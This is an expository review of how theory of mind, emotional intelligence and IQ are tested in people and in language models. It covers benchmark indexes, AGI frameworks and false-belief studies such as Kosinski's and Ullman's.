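# Testing psychological reasoning in language models: theory of mind, emotional intelligence and the prediction of human behaviour

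## Theory of mind, emotional intelligence and IQ: what they mean and how they are tested in people

Psychological reasoning means inferring what people believe, want, feel and intend, and using those inferences to predict their behaviour or respond to them. People do it when they guess why a friend has gone quiet, or realise that a colleague has not heard the news yet. Psychologists have studied this ability in children, adults and some animals. Since about 2023, researchers have also increasingly tested it in language models. These are computer programs trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, they can answer questions and hold conversations.

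Most rankings of language models rely on IQ-style tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics, code or abstract puzzles, where an examiner can check the answer without considering anyone's state of mind. In a test of psychological reasoning, the right answer depends on what a person thinks or feels. Researchers base these tests mostly on human research on theory of mind and emotional intelligence, and they draw on the much older study of IQ when they argue about what the scores mean.

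### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from a study of a chimpanzee by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used it for the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences, taken together, can be used to predict behaviour. They thought people attribute purpose most widely, followed by knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a later scheme with seven categories: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone sees or hears) and non-literal communication, such as irony.

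Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests, watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas either hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars, in some cases with a box or a box full of cement blocks in the way. The trainer stopped each tape before the man solved the problem, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room to avoid giving her hints. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

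Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood that the man wanted the bananas and had some knowledge of how to reach them. But she could have chosen correctly for other reasons. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, though they ruled this out because every scene contained all the objects. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the man's place and chosen what she would do there, which requires her to grasp his purpose but not what he knows. They conceded that the experiment could not distinguish these last two explanations from their own, and proposed further experiments. For instance, if Sarah was only imagining herself in the cage, swapping one actor for another should not change her choices.

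Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the experiments that followed and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs.

### The false-belief task

False beliefs are important in testing theory of mind because correctly predicting what someone with a true belief will do is little evidence that the observer has considered that belief. Bloom and German (2000) restate this point, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others had made in the 1970s. Suppose the chocolate is in the basket, and somebody comes in looking for food. An observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict that the newcomer will try the basket without considering what the newcomer believes. The observer's own knowledge and the newcomer's belief give different predictions only when the newcomer is wrong about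 where the chocolate is.

Child psychologists' main test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces their interest to Premack and Woodruff's question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. By its account, primatologists answered "no" and set the question aside for a time, and researchers began to ask when children acquire one. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first well-known version of the task in 1983, with a story about a boy called Maxi and his chocolate. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a shorter version in 1985, and most people now know the task by the names of its two dolls, Sally and Anne.

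In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. As controls, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where Sally first put it. A child who gets either of these wrong has lost track of the story, so a wrong answer about Sally doesn't show whether the child understands beliefs.

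A second common version uses a container with surprising contents. Children see a crayon box, say it contains crayons, and open it to find sweets. The experimenter then asks them what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box.

Wimmer and Perner told children two moved-object stories. According to their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three-to-four-year-olds answered correctly in both stories, compared with 57% of four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of six-to-nine-year-olds. When the four-to-six-year-olds made errors, they had forgotten where the object started only about a fifth of the time, so forgetting was not the main cause. The stories then continued with the character wanting either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to help a friend find it. In 85% of cases, children who had understood his mistake also predicted that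 he would send the friend to the empty place and the rival, by accident, to where the object really was.

Many laboratories repeated the experiment with variations, and for a while their results seemed to conflict. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies to resolve the disagreement. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children up to about three years and five months scored below 50% because they said, with some consistency, that the character would look where the object really was. The average child reached 50% at 44 months, and children did reliably better than chance from their fourth birthday. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were multiplied by 2.94 for each further year of age, so odds of 1 at 44 months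 become 2.94 at 56 months, or about 75% correct.

Most of the variations made no difference. Children did no better with real people than with puppets, no better on "where will he look?" than on "what does he think?", and no better when the question concerned their own earlier mistake. Five factors, such as whether the story presented the move as a trick on the character, affected performance similarly at all ages, and children still went from wrong answers to right ones as they got older. Only one other factor, whether the question spelled out the moment it was about ("when Maxi comes back"), had an effect that changed with age. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding really does change in these years.

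Two kinds of evidence complicate that conclusion, one suggesting that children understand false beliefs earlier and the other that they do so later. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy describe experiments that measure where young children look or how they act, instead of asking them a question, and that suggest some competence well before age four. Medical Xpress (2021) reported a study in which William Fabricius and colleagues added a third box to the Maxi story. The chocolate starts in the blue box and Maxi's mother moves it to the green one, while the red box is not used. Young children said "blue" half the time and "red" half the time. They seem to have worked out that Maxi would look in the wrong box, but not that he believed the chocolate was still in the blue one. With only two boxes, children who reason this way give the same answer as children who understand Maxi's false belief, so the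 standard task may overestimate what four- and five-year-olds understand.

Researchers make the task harder by nesting mental states, asking what one person thinks about another person's thoughts. Chen and colleagues call the number of mental states in a question its order. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second order. Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four steps of nesting are enough to make people uncomfortable.

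### Emotional intelligence

The idea of a separate intelligence for dealing with people goes back at least to 1920, when the psychologist E. L. Thorndike described "social intelligence" as the ability to understand people and act wisely towards them. It proved hard to measure, and by 1960 Lee Cronbach, an authority on testing, had concluded that it was still undefined and unmeasured after fifty years of on-and-off research.

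Salovey and Mayer (1990), in *Emotional Intelligence*, carved out a narrower part of it. They defined emotional intelligence as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's feelings, to tell those feelings apart, and to use the information to guide thought and action. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in *Emotional Intelligence*, set out the form that the theory took later, with four branches that run roughly from basic skills to complex ones. Their example is a young man who visits a friend in hospital after a car accident:

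- **Perceiving emotions.** He sees worry in the faces of the family, and notices in himself some fear and a guilty relief at having been spared.
- **Using emotions to help thinking.** The anxiety around him turns his attention from himself to his friend, and the energy that comes with his own feelings moves him to go and talk to the relatives.
- **Understanding emotions.** He recognises the family's state as shock, a rapid mixture of surprise and sadness, and can reason about how it will change over time.
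- **Managing emotions.** He steadies himself, asks the parents how they are holding up, and listens.

Emotional intelligence can be measured with an ability test, in which people solve problems, or with a self-report questionnaire, in which they rate themselves. In one item from the ability test that Mayer and colleagues developed, people choose which feeling, when it grows stronger and joins with a sense of injustice, is most likely to lead to anger. The choices are frustration, guilt, melancholy and fatigue, and the best answer is frustration, though it is hard to settle who should decide which answer is best. In a questionnaire, people rate statements such as "I understand my emotions well". Their ratings depend on their mood, their vanity and whether anyone has told them how well they read others. Mayer and colleagues report that such self-ratings agree poorly with measured ability.

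The questionnaires largely measure personality. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) combined 142 data sets covering more than 36,000 people and compared both kinds of measure with a general personality score, which sums up what the five standard personality traits have in common. Self-reported emotional intelligence correlated .85 with that score and ability tests correlated .28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Robinson (2024), in *Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence*, describes a consensus that there are grounds for preferring ability tests. From here on, "emotional intelligence" means the ability.

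### IQ and the general factor

Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon produced the first practical intelligence test in 1905. It gave one overall score, which, as *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* recounts, eventually turned into the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A modern IQ test is a collection of short and quite different tasks. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, or WAIS-5, came out in 2024, and Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5*, the publisher's brochure, lists twenty of them. Ten make up the main battery, which takes about an hour and covers five areas:

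| Area | Main subtests | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities, Vocabulary | Explain how two things are alike |
| Visual spatial | Block Design, Visual Puzzles | Copy a flat pattern with blocks |
| Fluid reasoning | Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights | Find the missing piece of an abstract pattern |
| Working memory | Digit Sequencing, Running Digits | Hear a string of digits and repeat them in order |
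| Processing speed | Coding, Symbol Search | Turn numbers into symbols against the clock |

The examiner compares the results with those of other people of the same age. The average score is set at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so a person who scores 115 has done better than about 84% of their age group.

Little of this content is social, though some questions are hard to classify. Salovey and Mayer mention an old intelligence-test question about what you would do if you found a stamped, addressed letter on the pavement. Psychologists counted it as a test of verbal intelligence, but answering it also requires some social knowledge and perhaps some morality.

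Charles Spearman discovered in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, even when the tests look very different. The general factor, or g, accounts statistically for this tendency. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe a hierarchy with single tests at the bottom, areas such as memory or speed above them, and g at the top. When a wide range of people take a varied set of tests, g accounts for about 40% of the differences in their scores. The rest comes from strengths in particular areas, skill at a particular test, error and luck.

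The presence of g in test data is among the best-established findings in psychology. John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 earlier studies and found it in every one. Its cause is unknown. It could reflect a single property of the brain, but Godfrey Thomson showed long ago how the same pattern of correlations could arise without one. It also describes differences between people, so if everyone scored the same there would be no g to find, however clever they all were. Deary and colleagues add that g "is far from being all that matters", since people differ in many ways that intelligence tests do not capture.

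### Terms for judging a test

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. It is doubtful for broad self-report questionnaires of emotional intelligence. *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance* reports that scores on these questionnaires correlated .29 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, but the correlation disappeared after controlling for seven things psychologists could already measure, including conscientiousness, extraversion and general mental ability.

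A human baseline is a set of scores from people who took the same test, used for comparison with other scores. The WAIS-5 baseline comes from 2,020 people (Pearson, 2025). The choice of people matters a good deal. For example, 75% correct on the false-belief task is ordinary for a child of four years and eight months but would be very unusual for an adult.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training text. The story of Sally's marble appears in so many articles and textbooks that a model could complete it from memory. To avoid this, some researchers write all their items from scratch.

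A reasoning model is a language model that is trained further, largely on problems with checkable answers, to work through a problem at length before answering. Given the Sally story, such a model might write out who was in the room at each moment before naming the basket. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that such intermediate text improves performance on various logic and relational reasoning tasks.

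### From children to adults and machines

Psychologists designed the false-belief task to separate three-year-olds from five-year-olds, and it does this well. It also revealed a specific difficulty in autism. Wellman and colleagues recount that autistic children who reason competently about physical things often fail the task, whereas children with Down syndrome at the same mental age often pass.

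The false-belief test is poorly suited to ranking healthy adults, because a test can rank people only if their scores differ. Extrapolating the curve of Wellman and colleagues to age six gives more than 90% correct answers. Nearly all adults should pass, and the few errors would mostly reflect inattention. The WAIS-5, by contrast, has items for a wide range of ability, and lets examiners start at a later point with people they suspect of being gifted.

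Testing machines raises a further problem that harder items alone do not solve. Passing the false-belief task is informative about a child because psychologists know what children can remember at three, which mistakes they make, and how their answers correlate with pretend play and family conversation. None of this knowledge applies to a language model by default. The story may have appeared many times in the model's training data. The model may also use a shortcut, as the children with the two boxes apparently did, but not necessarily the same one. Keller and Eisenmann therefore doubt that theory-of-mind tests that are valid for people can establish whether a language model has a theory of mind.

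Failures are no easier to interpret than successes. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades over whether a child who fails lacks the concept or just struggled with the memory load or the wording. Wellman and colleagues needed hundreds of experimental conditions to make progress on that question for a single task. The same question arises when a machine fails the task, but the other possible causes of failure are different.

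## What the main benchmarks for language models measure, and how little of it is social

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark covers everything, so people looking for the best model often use an index that averages several. A prominent one is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers.

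Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, the current one in late 2026. The index averages nine tests in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce documents for a simulated business project lasting several weeks | Pass-or-fail checks, plus AI judges who compare analysis and presentation |
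| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office work across simulated apps, such as email and spreadsheets | Software checks on the final state of the apps |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents | AI judge with a list of criteria, all of which the answer must meet |
| FrontierCode | 15% | Change the code of open-source projects | Automatic tests and an AI judge |
| Terminal-Bench | 10% | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | Automatic tests |
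| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Complete scientific tasks on the command line | Automatic tests |
| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | Automatic grading of numbers, formulas and code |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions | Accuracy, and a separate score for not making things up |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 very hard academic questions | AI check against the correct answer |

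None of the nine benchmarks directly tests reasoning about a person's mind. AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which together make up a fifth of the index, come closest. The source files for AA-Briefcase include emails, chat logs and interview transcripts, so a model may sometimes need to work out what a client or colleague wants. The AutomationBench-AA tasks cover areas including sales, customer support and human resources. But neither benchmark has a separate score for understanding people, and the AA-Briefcase instructions state that the model cannot interact with the user during the task.

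Artificial Analysis runs fourteen more tests and reports them outside the index. Two of these, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, require the model to reply to someone in a conversation about health. The other twelve cover things like legal work, data analysis, charts, foreign languages and following instructions.

The index used to include a little more conversation. One of its tests was τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the model deals with a simulated customer of a phone company. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with τ³-Bench Banking, a harder test of the same kind. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) was still updating τ³-Bench Banking as part of the index, but the test is not among the nine in version 5.0.1.

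Some academic benchmark suites do include social questions. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has a section on social awareness with four components. Its theory-of-mind component has 156 multiple-choice questions, some of them from an earlier collection that covers sarcasm and false beliefs. Random guessing would get 19.1% of the 156 right. Suitable questions therefore exist, and adding them to a general index would take little work.

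### How quickly models use up the checkable tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

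Index makers respond by replacing old tests with new ones. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). According to VentureBeat, AI companies had long cited these three in their marketing. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the change as a move from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests.

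The new tests leave some room for higher scores again. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, at 26.0 out of 100 on version 5.0. When the knowledge, mathematics and programming tests became too easy, Artificial Analysis replaced them with harder tests of office work, science and programming, but it added no new measure of how models deal with people.

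### Giving chatbots a human IQ test

Another way to measure a model is to give it a test that psychologists made for people. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT part of the third edition of the Wechsler test, an older version of the WAIS-5, and described the result in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. ChatGPT could take only five of the eleven subtests, because the nonverbal ones require eyes and hands and Roivainen judged that the digit-memory subtest made no sense for a chatbot. Its estimated verbal IQ on those five was 155, higher than 99.9% of the Americans in the comparison sample.

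The same chatbot could not answer the riddle "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?" It replied that it did not know which Sebastian the question meant. Roivainen concluded that IQ tests do not measure some aspects of intelligence.

Roivainen treated the score of 155 as a sign of high general intelligence because verbal IQ and overall IQ are closely related in people. Nobody had shown that this relation holds for language models, and later results suggest that it doesn't. In 2025, researchers adapted a much wider range of human tests for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories.

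### "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) report those later results in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To express this as a number, they start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test data. Like the hierarchy that Deary and colleagues describe, it arranges abilities in layers, with g at the top.

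*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. The list includes reasoning, several kinds of memory, reaction speed, touch and smell, but no social or emotional ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Theory of mind is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 2% of the total, the same as deduction and half as much as induction.

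The sample question is about a can of mouldy Pringles. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. She can't see inside the can, so the answer is no. The question resembles the crayon-box task for children, except that the model doesn't have to say what Mary thinks is inside.

A few other items involve people. The vision domain includes recognising facial expressions, the speed domain includes an item on identifying the angriest voice, and the knowledge domain includes psychology questions such as naming the Big Five personality traits. Naming those traits doesn't require skill at reading people.

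GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. Theory of mind is worth two points, of which GPT-4 got none and GPT-5 got both. Because scores come in whole points, this part of the test can record little more than failure, partial success or success, and GPT-4's zero does not necessarily mean that it got every theory of mind question wrong. GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI by this measure, and theory of mind accounted for none of the shortfall. A model with no theory of mind could still score 98%.

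Theory of mind has a small weight partly because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a measure grounded in human test data and chose CHC theory, which draws on tests that were mostly not designed to measure social skill. They describe their scheme as a set of well-defined tasks that anyone can assess by hand, rather than a fixed dataset. Another tester could therefore choose harder theory-of-mind questions, but their weight would still be 2%.

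### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives social ability a much larger place. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are "composite faculties", meaning they draw on several basic ones at once.

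They define social cognition as the ability to process social information and respond appropriately in social situations. Their appendix divides it further:

- **Social perception:** interpreting cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language.
- **Theory of mind:** reasoning about other people's beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, expectations and perspectives.
- **Social skills:** understanding social norms and acting on them. This covers cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, and the authors note that the last two could count as harmful abilities.

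Most of emotional intelligence fits in this list. Perceiving emotions is part of social perception, and understanding them is part of theory of mind. The list has no entry for managing emotions, the fourth branch in Mayer and colleagues' theory, although calming an upset person presumably takes some of the listed social skills.

Burnell and colleagues propose to measure each faculty in three stages:

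1. Testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks. The tasks should target particular abilities, stay private so that models cannot have trained on them, vary in format and difficulty, and undergo checks by an independent party.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. Testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and draw up a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

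Because the result is a profile, it would show the gap if a model beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at social cognition. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, weak theory of mind lowers a model's score by at most two points. However, Hendrycks and colleagues scored real models. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of hypothetical systems, since many of the necessary tests did not exist yet. They found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

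### What the Kaggle competition produced

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, asked the public to design tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 prize pool and five tracks, covering the four faculties above and executive functions. The two best entries in each track would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April 2026. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Nicholas Kang of Kaggle presented the contest as a way to bring in knowledge that a laboratory lacks.

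The winning entries that drew the most public discussion tested other faculties. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, one grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Another went to an entry that users of the forum Hacker News dismissed as AI-generated. In the executive functions track, a prize went to Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games whose goal or rules change halfway through. One of its two designers, zxsimon, described it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post that also explains what makes a game usable as a test of thinking.

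, a blog post that also explains what makes a game usable as a test of thinking.

### Why so few tests are social

Benchmarks measure little social ability partly because social answers are harder to grade. In the blog post on Turn Bench, zxsimon recommends games with a clear winning strategy that corresponds closely to the ability being tested. Comforting a friend has no such strategy. Another entrant, Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, built a test around scheduling work shifts, because software can calculate the best schedule and compare the model's answer with it. Even in a contest meant to widen what benchmarks cover, a problem with a provable answer was clearly attractive.

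But the difficulty of grading can't explain the whole imbalance. Many theory-of-mind questions have definite answers, such as that Sally will look in the basket or that Mary does not know about the mould, so grading is a poor explanation for the absence of false-belief questions. It is a good reason for the shortage of tests of emotional support, although Artificial Analysis already accepts a good deal of judgement in its scoring. AI judges help to score AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and GDP.pdf, which together make up 35% of the index, and in AA-Briefcase they decide which of two documents looks more professional. A panel of AI judges could at least try to decide which of two replies shows a better grasp of what someone is worried about.

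Training also favours mathematics and coding. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, because a program can mark millions of solutions quickly and consistently. Mathematics and coding tests are therefore useful to them long before anyone publishes a ranking. This helps to explain what developers work on, but Artificial Analysis can choose tests without needing to train a model on them. If anything, buyers should want independent tests of the abilities that training is likely to neglect. It is also unclear how far training has neglected theory of mind. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 4 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 out of 2 in theory of mind, and gave GPT-5 full marks in both.

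Commercial demand is another possible explanation for the choice of tests. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis chose the new tests in version 4.0 of its index to measure work that people get paid to do, and coding and knowledge work now make up half the index. Companies pay for software, so demand explains the coding tests well. It is a weaker explanation for the physics problems, which few companies pay anyone to solve, and for the lack of conversation. Companies also pay people to sell, teach, negotiate, manage staff and calm angry customers, and people in these jobs spend much of the day working out what someone else thinks or wants.

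A more practical obstacle is that Artificial Analysis tests all models under identical conditions, which is easy with a physics problem. In a conversation, the other person's second remark depends on the model's first reply, so no two models face quite the same test. Testers can use a simulated person, as the customer-service tests do, but then the result depends partly on how realistic the simulation is.

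### The case for relying on whole tasks

Someone could accept all of this and still see no need for separate social tests. If a job requires social skill, a model without it will do the job badly, and a realistic test of the whole job will show this. For example, a consultant who misreads what the client wants writes the wrong report. On this view, a separate score for theory of mind adds nothing, because the only parts of the ability that matter are those that affect the result, and the job test already covers them.

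Some people who build cognitive tests support this argument. zxsimon doubts that a good score on Turn Bench carries over to real work, and thinks the link weakens as a test moves further from the task a model will do. Burnell and colleagues say it is critical to test a system on the workflows where it will be used. They regard whole-task tests, which inform decisions about deployment, as complementary to cognitive tests, which help explain why a model fails.

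However, whole-task tests can capture social skill only if the tasks involve interacting with people, and few tasks in the current index do. A model working on AA-Briefcase can't ask the client what a vague request means, or notice that the client has misunderstood the answer. It has to write down its assumptions and carry on. AutomationBench-AA includes customer support, but its score depends on whether the apps end up in the right state. The argument that whole-task tests capture social skill would be much stronger for an index built around long conversations with customers, patients or colleagues.

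Even then, a single score would not show why a model had failed. It might have misjudged what the customer believed or forgotten the refund policy, and a developer would need to fix these differently. Nobody has established how much the difference matters in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with poor social understanding to struggle in complex dealings with people, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to show that weakness in a particular faculty worsens performance in real work.

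## Short stories about false beliefs, hints and social blunders

In the oldest tests of psychological reasoning in language models, the model reads a short story adapted from child psychology and has to work out what one of the characters thinks. In early 2023, these tests started a public argument about whether language models had acquired theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models forty false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

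Critics pointed out that a model could get these stories right for the wrong reasons. Kosinski rewrote the test in response, and the journal PNAS published the new version in 2024.

### One story and its controls

In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label without opening it or looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of ___, which checks whether the model has followed the story. In the second, she phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of ___, which tests what the model predicts she believes. GPT-4 completed the first sentence with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" in all 1,000 attempts.

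A model could give both answers without tracking what Sam knows, for instance by repeating the label whenever a question is about her. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), therefore adds three controls in which Sam's belief is true. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate swapped throughout, making eight scenarios per task.

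| Scenario | What happens | What Sam should tell her friend | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam only reads the wrong label | Chocolate | 100% |
| False belief, reversed | The bag holds chocolate and the label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | 100% |
| Open container | Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | 88.5% |
| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | 99.7% |
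| Informed protagonist | A cousin tells Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | Popcorn | 99.6% |

A model that always repeats the label would be right about Sam in four of the eight scenarios, and one that always assumes she is mistaken would be right in two. Neither would get any credit, because Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model completed both sentences correctly in all eight scenarios.

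Under this strict rule, a model that handles each scenario correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, solves about 43% of the tasks (0.9^8). To solve 75%, it needs to be right about 96.5% of the time. In practice, errors are probably not independent. A model that fails the same control in every task solves none of them, even if it makes no other mistakes, so a low score could reflect general unreliability or a single missing inference.

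The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the forty tasks. It solved 90% of those about containers with surprising contents and 60% of those in which someone moves an object while the main character is away. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3-davinci-003, each solved 20%. GPT-3-davinci-003 had solved 90% of the original stories, but its score fell to 60% when Kosinski reworded them on reviewers' advice, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. The controls thus removed most of the evidence for theory of mind in GPT-3-davinci-003, but much less of it in GPT-4.

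Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds, using averages that Wellman and colleagues had calculated for children. He required GPT-4 to get eight matched scenarios right. Researchers do not usually hold children to such a strict standard, so nobody knows how six-year-olds would score under it.

Kosinski also tried to rule out contamination. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the first versions of the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. The data almost certainly included other stories with the same plot, but Kosinski considers this part of his argument. He suggests that models may learn to track beliefs as a by-product of training on text full of people with different beliefs, much as children seem to learn from family conversation.

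### Small changes and wrong answers

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper. He changed a detail in each of two stories from it so that the usual answer became wrong. One was the story of Sam and the popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and John comes back. Ullman tested GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's study at the time, and recorded how likely it was to give each answer.

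| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
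| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | John thinks the cat is in the chest, where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around the room | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

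Some answers also depended on irrelevant features of the text. In the story with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" more often than with "chocolate", although it had just predicted that Sam believed the bag held chocolate. Ullman had originally reported "chocolate" for this sentence too, and he traced the difference to an extra space in his first version of the story.

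Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that could answer a hundred small multiplications, such as 5 × 5, but not 213 × 261 would score above 99%. Its one failure would still suggest that it had memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

Kosinski replied that eight alterations of two hand-picked stories do not show how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Perhaps GPT-3.5 did not understand transparency, just as poor children once got an intelligence-test question wrong because they did not know what a regatta was.

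In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) estimated how often models fail by writing up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on the unaltered stories about moved objects, 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It was never right when the container was transparent or when "on" replaced "in". An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations. Newer models did better on the standard plot but worse when a change meant it no longer applied.

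Shapira and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people rarely write down the obvious. Few people would write a story in which a man sees his cat on a box and walks over to it, so training data contains few such stories. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a question as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which the models went wrong. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to identify which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone could see inside, so Kosinski's suggestion about transparency probably doesn't explain the errors. Adding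 that Anna looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she looked and recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Accuracy was 27% when she instead recognised what was written on the label.

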